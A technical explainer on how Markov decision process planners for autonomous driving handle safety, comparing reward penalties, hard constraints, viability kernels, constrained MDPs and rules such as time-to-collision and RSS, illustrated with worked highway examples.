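# Hard safety rules in Markov decision process planning for autonomous driving

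## How a driving decision becomes a Markov decision process

An automated vehicle on a highway must repeatedly decide whether to stay in its lane and whether to change its speed. Many planners use a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which each action earns a reward and changes the situation, partly by chance. The planner predicts what may follow each action, adds up the expected rewards and carries out the action with the highest total. Designers usually include safety in this total as a negative reward for dangerous behaviour. Verbakel, Fusco and colleagues (2020), in *Decision making for autonomous vehicles*, objected that such a cost function "penalizes, but does not prohibit unsafe actions". Researchers have tried several ways to add safety rules that no reward can override, and the designs differ mostly in which part of the planner the rule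 acts on.

Verbakel and colleagues used a pipeline of separate modules. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. From this list, the decision maker chooses one discrete action, such as a lane change to the left. A path planner then draws a trajectory for the action, and low-level controllers steer and brake to follow it. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides driving into four layers, from top to bottom: route planning, behaviour, motion planning and feedback control. The decision maker belongs to the behavioural layer. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, also puts behaviour planning between the route and the trajectory, and notes that designers often model it as an MDP.

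Many current systems have no such layer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift towards single learned systems that turn sensor data into a motion plan, although many of these keep structured representations inside. MDP planning is still used, for example in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026), where a neural network guides the search. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026), from TNO, the Dutch research organisation that took part in Verbakel's study, presents a system in which a neural network handles routine driving and an optimisation-based planner takes over in unfamiliar situations.

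### A highway scene with nine actions

One scene serves as the example throughout. The ego vehicle, the vehicle whose planner is being discussed, drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right lane of a two-lane carriageway. A lorry 60 m ahead of it is travelling at 20 m/s. In the left lane, a car 20 m behind the ego vehicle is travelling at 33 m/s. All distances are bumper to bumper.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles meet if both keep their present speed and heading. The ego vehicle closes on the lorry at 5 m/s, so the TTC is (60 m)/(5 m/s) = 12 s. The car in the left lane closes at 8 m/s and would draw level after 2.5 s. This is a TTC only if the ego vehicle moves into the left lane in front of that car.

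The planner has nine actions, the same set that Verbakel and colleagues used: go left, keep the lane or go right, each combined with driving faster, at the same speed or slower. Their decision maker chose an action once a second, and driving faster or slower changed the speed by 1 m/s. Here the ego vehicle has no lane to its right, so only six of the nine actions are available.

If the ego vehicle moved left at once, it would not have to slow down behind the lorry, but it would pull out in front of a much faster car. Waiting has little downside. To pass the ego vehicle, the faster car has to close the 20 m gap and gain another two car lengths, about 30 m in all, which takes just under 4 s. The lorry is then still about 41 m away and the left lane is free. A planner can find the option of waiting and then changing lanes only if it plans several seconds ahead.

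### States, actions, rewards and values

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that what happens next depends only on the state and the chosen action. Verbakel and colleagues described each vehicle by seven numbers: its position along and across the road, speed, heading, lane, length and width. Their search required discrete states, so they rounded position to 8 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, speed to 1 m/s, and heading to 0.01 radians. They also stored the previous action in the state. For an ego vehicle and two others, as in the scene above, this gives about 10^17 states.

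The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. In the 2020 model, the other vehicles hold their speed and follow their lanes, and the uncertainty comes from rounding. One rounded state stands for a range of exact positions and speeds, so a single action typically leads to between 100 and 200 possible next states. The probabilities therefore reflect how coarse the grid is and don't account for other drivers braking or swerving.

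The *reward* r(s, a) is the immediate score for taking action a in state s. Verbakel and colleagues used a weighted sum of five features: staying near a reference speed, avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres, maintaining a high TTC, keeping right, and finishing a lane change once begun. They set the weights by hand after watching simulations. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and one decision a second, a reward 12 s away, about when the ego vehicle would reach the lorry, counts for 28% of its full value.

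A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *state value* V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from s onwards, and the *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a. If all later choices are the best available, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), and the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward for its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. Suppose, using invented numbers for the scene, that keeping lane and speed gives an immediate reward of 1. With probability 0.8 the faster car passes right away, leading to a state with value 10, and with probability 0.2 its driver stays behind, leading to a state with value 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) =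 9.1. The planner calculates the values of the other five actions in the same way and chooses the action with the highest value.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner receives only sensor readings that depend on the true state, not the state itself. It must therefore choose actions based on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. This makes the problem much harder to solve.

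### Searching a tree of possible futures

Computing a table of values for 10^17 states is infeasible, so these planners work online, searching outwards from the current state. Tree search puts the current state at the root, with branches for actions and their outcomes, and grows the tree until it reaches its time limit.

In *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving*, Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2025) show the usual search loop in a driving planner. The search first *selects* a path from the root to a node with no children. It *expands* that node by adding the state that a further action would produce. It then *simulates* the traffic under that action and scores the result, here from 0 to 1 for comfort, safety and obedience to traffic rules. Finally, it *backs up* the score along the path to the root, so that outcomes several steps ahead affect how the first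 action is rated. They stopped the loop after one second or 50 nodes. Median computing time was 114 ms with tree pruning and 196 ms without it.

This is Monte Carlo tree search, in which sampled futures supply the values. Its best-known form, UCT, selects at each node the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + C √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, N(s, a) the number that took action a there, and C a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. In the version that Bonet and Geffner (2012), in *Action Selection for MDPs*, set out, a new node gets its first value from a rollout, one simulated future in which a simple fixed policy makes the decisions. Each later result shifts Q(s, a) a little, so that it stays the average of all the results so far. Averages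 of samples have a weakness where safety is concerned: an outcome with a 1% chance has about a 60% chance of not turning up at all in 50 independent samples.

AO*, the other relevant variant, lists outcomes instead of sampling them. It keeps track of the best plan found so far, picks a node at the edge of that plan, and adds every available action and every next state with a probability above zero. It then estimates the values of the new states and applies the Bellman equation to each node on the way back to the root. If it never underestimates a value, it finds the best plan for the chosen horizon. Bonet and Geffner's Anytime AO* also copes with poor estimates, because it expands a node outside the current best plan with a set probability, one half by default. It can also stop whenever time runs out and return the best action so far, which is why Verbakel and colleagues chose a version of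 it. They estimated the value of a new state by assuming that the last reward would repeat until the end of the horizon.

Because AO* lists every outcome, its tree grows quickly. With six actions and 100 to 200 outcomes each, expanding one node adds 600 to 1,200 more, and a complete tree two decisions deep would have between 360,000 and 1.4 million leaf nodes, counting duplicates. AO* also needs explicit transition probabilities, whereas Monte Carlo tree search needs only a simulator that can restart from the current state. However, AO* can check a safety rule against every outcome the model allows at an expanded node, while Monte Carlo tree search can check it only against the outcomes the simulator happened to produce.

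In both searches, the vehicle carries out only the first action of the plan, then searches again from the new state that perception delivers. As Verbakel and colleagues noted, this resembles model predictive control (MPC), which also plans over a *receding horizon*. At each step, MPC solves an optimisation problem over a short stretch of future and applies only the first control input. Replanning corrects for prediction errors, but it does not make up for a horizon that is too short. Essalmi and colleagues simulated a slow vehicle ahead on a road whose left lane was about to end. A planner with a fixed horizon of 5 s pulled out to overtake and got stuck in the disappearing lane. Their tree search, which looked further ahead, kept the vehicle in its lane.

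### Constraints, and states that are already lost

A *soft constraint* adds a penalty to the objective, a negative reward for breaking the constraint, and the planner still compares all available actions. A *hard constraint* limits which actions the planner can choose. The planner maximises Q(s, a) only over the permitted set, meaning the actions that pass every safety check in state s, and it cannot choose an action outside that set, however high its value. In the scene above, a soft constraint would lower the score of pulling out in front of the faster car, while a hard constraint would exclude that action from the permitted set.

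The check is too weak if it tests only whether an action causes a collision in the next step. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a stationary queue blocks both lanes 30 m ahead. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how driving models react to sudden obstacles, uses a braking limit of 8 m/s² to identify collisions that no braking could prevent. At that rate the ego vehicle needs 25²/(2 × 8) = 39 m to stop, so it will hit the queue at about 12 m/s after 1.6 s. A rule that forbids only actual contact is not broken until the last step, when every remaining action breaks it.

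Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, make the same point in general terms: a planner that avoids failure states only one step at a time can reach a state where failure is unavoidable. The planner has to stay inside the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure for ever. A vehicle that has left the kernel will crash, even if it has not crashed yet. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states. In state 5 it has crashed, and in state 4 no action can prevent a crash, so the kernel is states 1 to 3.

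Roboticists call the states outside the kernel inevitable collision states. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* describes the region these states form as hardly larger than the obstacle at low speed but growing dramatically as speed rises. Under the same braking limit, a vehicle heading for a wall at 5 m/s can no longer stop in time once it is within 1.6 m of the wall. At 25 m/s, that distance is 39 m.

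To remain satisfiable at every step, a hard constraint must therefore permit only actions that keep the next state inside the kernel. Each such action leaves another available at the next step, so if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, and *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) identifies the kernel as the largest set of states that has it. The definition is too demanding for a road with unpredictable traffic, where some unlikely sequence of events can make almost any policy fail. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker version, which requires some policy to keep the system out of failure for T steps with probability 1 − δ.

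Even then the kernel is hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of the inevitable collision states are either overly cautious or fail to give a proper guarantee, and permanent safety is generally unattainable with moving obstacles. The kernel also depends on what the model allows the other vehicles to do. If the lorry in the running example holds its 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needs only 1.6 m of its 60 m gap to brake to the same speed. If the lorry could stop dead, the ego vehicle would travel 25 m during a one-second delay before braking and another 39 m while braking to a stop. The total of 64 m exceeds the gap, so the ego vehicle would already be outside the kernel unless it could steer clear.

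## Why a penalty discourages an unsafe action without prohibiting it

A planner that maximises expected reward multiplies every penalty by the probability of incurring it. Take two actions, one of them free of risk. The other gains g more in reward but causes a crash with probability p, and the designer has set a penalty K on crashing. The net advantage of the risky action is g − pK, so the planner chooses it whenever

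g > pK

In the highway scene, pulling out at once reduces the time the ego vehicle spends behind the lorry but forces a much faster car to brake. Suppose the early move gains 5 units of reward, and the driver behind fails to brake in time once in 10,000 cases. A penalty of 1,000 then lowers the action's value by only 0.1, so the planner pulls out. It waits only if the penalty exceeds 5/0.0001 = 50,000. If the crash would come three decisions later and γ is 0.9, discounting reduces the penalty to 73% of its size and raises the threshold to about 69,000.

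No crash penalty K rules out unsafe actions in every situation, because a large enough gain can outweigh the expected penalty. With K = 50,000, the planner accepts a crash risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for a gain of 5, and up to 1 in 1,000 for a gain of 50.

Verbakel and colleagues used a search reward with an even lower limit on the safety penalty. Each of its five features lies between 0 and 1 before weighting, so the TTC feature can lower an action's reward by at most its own weight per step, however dangerous the action is. Small terms can also affect which action ranks highest. In one decision they published, speed and safety made up nearly all of each action's value, yet the bonus for finishing a lane change, barely visible in the totals, significantly affected which action came out best.

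One can defend this kind of trade. People accept some risk every time they drive, and governments put a price on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggested stating all driving rewards in money. They noted that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a benefit of $1 justifies a risk of death of up to 1 in 11.6 million. On this view, a finite penalty is acceptable as long as the designer gets the price right.

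### The risk that published driving rewards accept

Most published penalties for crashing are far too low. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a program improves its driving policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They analysed the reward functions from ten of these in detail. In one of the ten tasks, collisions appeared to be impossible. For the other nine, they could estimate the total reward of three trips: staying parked, reaching the destination, and driving well for half the route and then crashing.

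Under seven of the nine reward functions, the trip that ended in a crash received a higher reward than staying parked, usually because the reward for progress was so large relative to the crash penalty. Liang and colleagues (2018) subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle but added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so less than 0.2 s of driving at 60 km/h offset the penalty. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, added 1 point per metre travelled and subtracted 0.00002 points for a total wreck.

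For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*: the share of successful trips, q, at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. With G for the total reward of a trip, q solves

G(parked) = q G(arrive) + (1 − q) G(crash)

At this point the vehicle completes q/(1 − q) full trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway. The distance per collision is therefore (q/(1 − q) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

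Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a vehicle to cross junctions with a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 s step. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20 m route, 4 s for a successful crossing and a 20 s limit for a vehicle that never moves. The total reward is then 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for crashing halfway. Setting off and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835. At that probability, about one attempt in six ends in a crash, which amounts to one collision every 0.11 km.

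The strictest of the nine reward functions, from Cai and colleagues (2019), allowed one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road standards do not apply. The estimates rest on guessed route lengths and speeds and leave out discounting, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

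Reward design has changed less since then than the rest of the field. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most publications added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without giving safety priority. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms. Three recent examples are *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) and *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table applies the same test to their rewards for arriving and crashing, leaving out all other terms and counting staying parked as zero.

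| Reward function | Arriving | Crashing | Share of trips that can end in a crash before staying parked scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | +25 | −10 (vehicle), −15 (pedestrian or cyclist) | 71%, 63% |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | up to +1, for progress | −1 | 50% |
| *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* | +0.5 | −3.5 | 12.5% |

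Under the *CorrectionPlanner* reward, a cautious plan that makes 90% of the possible progress without risk earns 0.9. A bolder plan that makes full progress but crashes with probability p earns 1 − 2p on average, which is more than the cautious plan earns if p is below 5%.

We cannot predict from these figures how often the trained vehicles crash, because a policy that can arrive safely still gets the highest reward by doing so, and on most roads it can. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Gigaflow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The paper's own reward, modelled on Gigaflow's, gives 0.25 for each waypoint on the route and, at its strictest setting, deducts about 2.4 for a collision at 50 km/h, which is about the reward for ten waypoints. Crashes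 can therefore be very rare even with a modest penalty, provided that driving safely seldom means making less progress.

The size of a penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case in which an obstacle blocks a vehicle's path and crashing into it can score better than waiting. The reward used by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), which Knox and colleagues also analysed, has this fault. It deducts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting for 10 s lowers the score as much as a crash. The crash also ends the trip, which stops the deductions for waiting.

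Some designers have moved away from summed rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards only route completion, with 100 points for the full route. A collision ends the trip and deducts 1 point, so the vehicle also loses whatever it could still have earned. On a demanding CARLA benchmark, the resulting policy scored 64, compared with 22 for a widely used planner trained on a summed reward. Ending the trip is still a finite penalty, however, and it shrinks as the vehicle nears the end of the route. A crash loses up to 101 points at the start, but only 2 with 1% of the route left. If the road ahead is permanently blocked with half the route to go, forcing a way through has a higher expected score than waiting unless the chance of a crash exceeds 50/51, or about 98%.

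*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a 3.2 s stretch of driving a score of −5, with no credit for progress, if it contains a collision or takes the vehicle more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Progress therefore cannot offset a crash in the same stretch. But training maximises the average score over many possible futures, so more progress in the futures without a crash can outweigh a small chance of a crash.

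A penalty also applies only to what the designer has chosen to measure. Sisask and colleagues deducted points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lanes entering the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA. About 84% came from a mismatch between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. In the other 16%, the vehicle avoided the stop line by driving through the oncoming lane. A hard constraint on crossing the same line would not have prohibited this maneuver either.

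### Why designers keep the penalty small

Designers do not just multiply the penalty by a thousand, because that can stop the learner from driving at all. Suppose arriving gives a reward of 1, crashing gives −K and staying parked gives 0. Driving is then better than staying parked only if fewer than one trip in K + 1 ends in a crash. With K = 1, a beginner that crashes on 40% of its trips still gains by driving. With K = 50,000, it would have to crash on fewer than one trip in 50,001, which no beginner manages. The learner finds that staying parked gives a higher reward, so it stops driving and gathers no more experience.

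Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. They don't think a beginner's lack of skill justifies changing the penalty permanently. Jaeger and colleagues instead kept the final deduction small, so that it would not punish a learner for starting to drive. *CorrectionPlanner* mentions a milder form of the problem, in which a planner drives very slowly to avoid collisions.

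Besides large crash penalties, rewards that a vehicle can collect while stationary can also cause it to stand still. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with the older summed reward and larger batches of data, the policy stayed parked on many routes, where it collected points for good position and heading. In other training runs, vehicles waited at green lights because they received the full reward for standing still at a red light, and the light would soon be red again.

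A large penalty magnifies model errors in a planner that searches a model, although such a planner has no training phase in which to get stuck. On the 8 m grid of Verbakel and colleagues, for example, rounding can assign some probability to an overlap between two vehicles that would never touch. If an action has a spurious 1% chance of a crash, a penalty of 50,000 lowers its value by 500. The planner may then reject ordinary manoeuvres near other vehicles.

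### When a large enough penalty does prohibit

In theory, a finite penalty can be enough to prevent unsafe actions. Massiani and colleagues proved this for deterministic dynamics, where each action has exactly one outcome. Their theorem also requires bounded rewards, a planner that finds an exactly optimal policy, and an upper limit T on the number of steps between leaving the viability kernel and failing. When the penalty exceeds some threshold K*, every optimal policy stays inside the kernel forever and earns as much reward as any safe policy can, and raising the penalty further has no effect.

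The proof compares the best case outside the kernel with the worst case inside it. Let R be the highest reward per step outside the kernel. A vehicle that has left can collect at most R for T + 1 steps, and the penalty then counts for at least γ^T of its size. Its value is therefore at most

R (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^T K

Inside the kernel, the vehicle can count on at least V_min, the lowest value that the best safe policy has in any state of the kernel. The last ingredient is the reward gap Δ, the most that an action leading out of the kernel can earn in its own step over one that stays inside. Leaving never pays if Δ plus γ times the value outside is less than γ V_min. Solving for K gives the threshold:

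K* = [ R (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

If R = 1, Δ = 1, V_min = 0 and failure is ten steps away, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the bracket 6.86 + 1.11 = 7.97. Dividing by 0.9^10 = 0.349 gives a threshold of about 23. With a discount factor of 0.6, the bracket is only 4.16, but dividing by 0.6^10 ≈ 0.006 raises the threshold to about 690. The penalty has to be much larger because the lower discount factor gives a crash ten steps away much less weight.

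*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar result for a penalty that recurs at every step after failure. With rewards between r_min and r_max and at most H steps to failure, the penalty per step must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max. For rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.87 per step, a discounted total of about 19, which is close to the 23 above.

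The threshold here is 23, far below the 50,000 in the highway scene, because the dynamics are deterministic. An action either leads to a crash or does not, so p is 0 or 1, and the penalty is never multiplied by one ten-thousandth as it is in the highway scene.

The formula also shows which reward designs require a large penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it falls to the surface or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero sufficed. When they rewarded every position near that orbit, regardless of speed, the satellite could also earn reward in states from which it was bound to fail, and the penalty had to be 111. Deducting reward for high speed and thruster use, which lowered the reward in some safe states, required a penalty of 136.

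Driving rewards often include a reward for speed, which the vehicle still receives when it is going too fast to stop, and a penalty for lost time, which applies even when the vehicle is waiting in safety. Suppose that in the example with γ = 0.9 the worst safe option gives a reward of −1 per step forever, instead of 0. V_min then falls to −10, the reward gap grows to 2, and the threshold rises from 23 to about 55.

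Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising failure as early as possible. If leaving the kernel counts as the failure, T is 0 and the threshold drops from 23 to 2.1, or from 690 to 2.7 at the lower discount factor. On the road, this would mean penalising the vehicle as soon as it can no longer stop in time, rather than at impact. The designer then has to know where the kernel ends, and a hard safety check requires the same information.

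### What changes when traffic is random

Massiani and colleagues expected their result to extend to random dynamics but did not prove it. A short argument gives sufficient conditions. Suppose that a policy with no crash risk exists, with value V₀, and that every other policy has a discounted crash probability of at least ε. If no policy can collect more than G in reward, a risky policy is worth at most G − εK. The risk-free policy is better whenever

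K > (G − V₀)/ε

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, G is 10. If V₀ is 0 and the minimum risk ε is 1 in 10,000, any penalty above 100,000 is large enough. The argument now relies on this minimum risk instead of on determinism.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, such a minimum exists because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, but it can be extremely small. If a crash in Verbakel and colleagues' model requires one particular outcome in each of three successive steps, and each outcome has a probability of 1 in 150, the risk is about 1 in 3.4 million. The sufficient penalty is around 34 million, even before discounting.

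When choices are continuous, there may be no finite penalty large enough to prevent a violation. Suppose a following distance is free of risk, and that shortening it by x metres gains 0.1x in reward but brings a crash probability of 0.0001x². If a crash carries a penalty of K, the planner maximises its expected reward at x = 500/K. For K = 50,000 that is 1 cm, which hardly matters in practice, but x is above zero for every finite K.

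The argument fails if no policy is free of risk, as on a public road, where another driver could always swerve into the ego vehicle. As K grows, differences in reward matter less, and the planner approaches the policy with the lowest crash probability, however little progress it makes. That policy may be to stay parked. Massiani and colleagues likewise expected penalties to harm performance in this case, and suggested setting a limit on the risk.

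### A limit on risk in place of a price

A *constrained MDP* sets such a limit. Besides the reward r, each step has a cost c, and the planner looks for the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all possible futures and d is the limit. If c is 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the discounted probability of crashing. Massiani and colleagues solved this problem with a penalty for d = 0, and showed that a penalty may not be enough when d is above zero.

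One example has a safe state and a failure state. From the safe state, the vehicle can stay for a reward of 0, or take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the risk limit is 0.01. The example counts only a single choice, so if the vehicle takes the risky action with probability θ, the discounted reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The risk limit therefore allows θ to be at most 0.1, and the best permitted policy takes the risky action one time in ten.

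Now replace the limit with a penalty K, which falls due one step after the failure. The planner maximises

0.1θ (1 − 0.1K)

No value of the penalty K makes the policy that the designer wants the only optimal one. If K is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and the vehicle always takes the risk. If K is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, and it never does. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so the designer's policy ties with all the others, including always taking the risk, which has ten times the allowed crash probability.

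Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may need a policy that chooses at random between a risky and a safe action. Under a fixed penalty, mixing two actions can be optimal only if their values are equal, and then every mix is equally good. Some planners avoid this problem by tracking reward and cost separately during tree search.

A limit on average cost is weaker than a hard constraint on each action. A policy that drives safely in nine situations out of ten and recklessly in the tenth can satisfy it. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple penalties outperformed algorithms designed for problems with such limits.

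### Crashes too rare to sample

All these thresholds assume that the planner knows the exact value of each action. Real planners estimate it, often by averaging simulated trips, and a large penalty on a rare event makes that average unreliable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proved a lower bound on the spread. If a trip scores −K with probability p and otherwise between −1 and 1, its variance satisfies

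Var ≥ pK² − (pK + 1 − p)²

To keep the probability of an accident as low as p, they argued, the accident penalty K must be much larger than 1/p. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and K is 100,000, ten times 1/p. The variance of a trip's score is then at least 999,879, and the standard deviation is about 1,000, although every trip without an accident scores between −1 and 1. Reducing the standard error of the average score to 1 requires a million simulated trips, and even that error is as large as the difference between a mediocre trip and a perfect one.

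Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered an accident probability of one in a billion, at which a learner would need a billion trips on average to encounter one accident. They concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the system.

Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the search runs 1,000 independent rollouts of an action that causes a crash once in 10,000 times. The chance that none of them contains a crash is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. When none does, the penalty K never enters the average, and the action appears to carry no crash risk whether K is 50,000 or 50 billion.

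In most of the remaining searches, exactly one rollout crashes, so the planner estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. With K = 50,000, it calculates an expected penalty of 50 instead of the true 5. The same planner in the same situation can therefore ignore a danger one second and overreact to it the next. Raising the penalty makes the overreaction worse and has no effect on the 90% of searches that miss the crash.

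More sampling helps, but slowly. It takes about 30,000 rollouts of that one action to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such crash, whereas the search by Essalmi and colleagues stopped after at most 50 nodes.

AO* considers every outcome the model includes at the nodes it expands, even rare ones, but it cannot consider outcomes the model leaves out. In the model of Verbakel and colleagues, a sudden swerve by another vehicle has probability zero, so any penalty for it is multiplied by zero and has no effect. A hard constraint checked against the same model would also miss the swerve. To cover it, the designer has to include the swerve in the safety check, which does not require estimating its probability.

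### When every action carries some risk

If a hard constraint allows only actions with zero risk, and every available action carries some risk, the planner has nothing to choose from. The designer must decide in advance how to handle this case. They can tolerate a small risk or leave certain events out of the check, such as a lorry that stops instantly. They can also prepare a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking in lane, for use when nothing else is permitted.

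A penalty is more useful in this situation because it still ranks the bad options. In the earlier example of the stationary queue, full braking cuts the impact speed from 25 m/s to about 12 m/s, but a rule that only forbids collisions treats braking and not braking alike. Cai and colleagues used a crash penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the impact speed in m/s. Braking reduces this penalty by about 77%, so the planner brakes.

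## What a safety rule computes, and what it assumes about other road users

A safety rule permits or forbids an action based on what the vehicle can measure now, mainly positions and speeds. Whether the action leads to a crash also depends on what other drivers do next, so every rule includes an assumption about their behavior. The common rules differ mostly in this assumption. In the highway scene, some allow the ego vehicle to pull out in front of the faster car and others forbid it.

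### Time to collision

The simplest rule forbids an action if the TTC would fall below a threshold. For two vehicles in the same lane, it needs only the gap d, the speed of the rear vehicle v_r and the speed of the front vehicle v_f:

TTC = d/(v_r − v_f) if v_r > v_f, and infinity otherwise

If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of the faster car, the TTC is 2.5 s, so Verbakel and colleagues' threshold of 1.5 s permits the lane change. How hard the driver behind must then brake to match the ego vehicle's speed depends on their reaction time, which does not affect the TTC. If the driver starts to brake after 1 s, 12 m of the 20 m gap remain, and moderate braking of 2.7 m/s² is enough. If the driver needs 2 s, only 4 m remain, and matching speed takes emergency braking of 8 m/s².

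A minimum time-to-collision (TTC) rule sets no minimum gap between cars travelling at the same speed. Two cars 5 m apart at 25 m/s have an infinite TTC, so they pass any threshold. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind reacts after 1 s, the gap shrinks by 4 m before the rear car starts to brake. Even if the rear car then brakes just as hard, it hits the front car about an eighth of a second later, at a relative speed of 8 m/s.

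Wang, Jiang and Chen (2025), in *MDP-Based High-Level Decision-Making for Combining Safety and Optimality*, write the threshold as a distance. Their vehicle may not simply continue in its lane if

0 < d < (v_r − v_f) × threshold

This form avoids dividing by zero but has the same weakness. When the speeds are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition never applies.

The assumption of constant heading causes another problem. Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes are on parallel paths, so their TTC is infinite, although a lane change by either would bring them into contact.

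### Empty gaps in the next lane

Designers therefore often add a rule that uses positions and lane numbers to forbid a lane change if another vehicle occupies a certain stretch of the target lane. In the version by Verbakel and colleagues, the stretch runs from the ego vehicle to 30 m ahead of it. It includes a car alongside or just in front, but not the car 20 m behind in the highway scene, so this rule also allows pulling out. Extending the stretch 30 m to the rear would forbid it.

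No fixed stretch length suits all speeds. A car 35 m behind and closing at 20 m/s is outside even the extended stretch, and its TTC is 1.75 s, so both rules would let the ego vehicle pull out in front of it. In a traffic jam where drivers leave 10 m between cars, the stretch is never empty, so the ego vehicle can never change lanes.

Wang and colleagues use an ellipse instead of a stretch of lane. With x for the position along the road and y for the position across it, the ego vehicle e must satisfy

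((x_e − x_j)/Δx)² + ((y_e − y_j)/Δy)² ≥ 1

for every other vehicle j. The sizes of the two vehicles determine Δx and Δy. The ellipse protects every side of a vehicle, but its size does not depend on speed either.

### The safe following distance of RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the assumption that everyone carries on as before with a bounded worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their rule for following another car assumes that the front car may brake at any moment, at up to b_max. The rear car needs a reaction time ρ, during which it may even accelerate at a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

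d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max) }

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers during its reaction time, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops.

In the highway lane change, the faster car is the rear car. With a reaction time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, RSS requires a gap of 33 + 1 + 153 − 39, or about 148 m. The actual gap is 20 m, so RSS forbids the lane change that the TTC threshold permits. Under the same assumptions, the two cars driving 5 m apart at 25 m/s should be 78 m apart.

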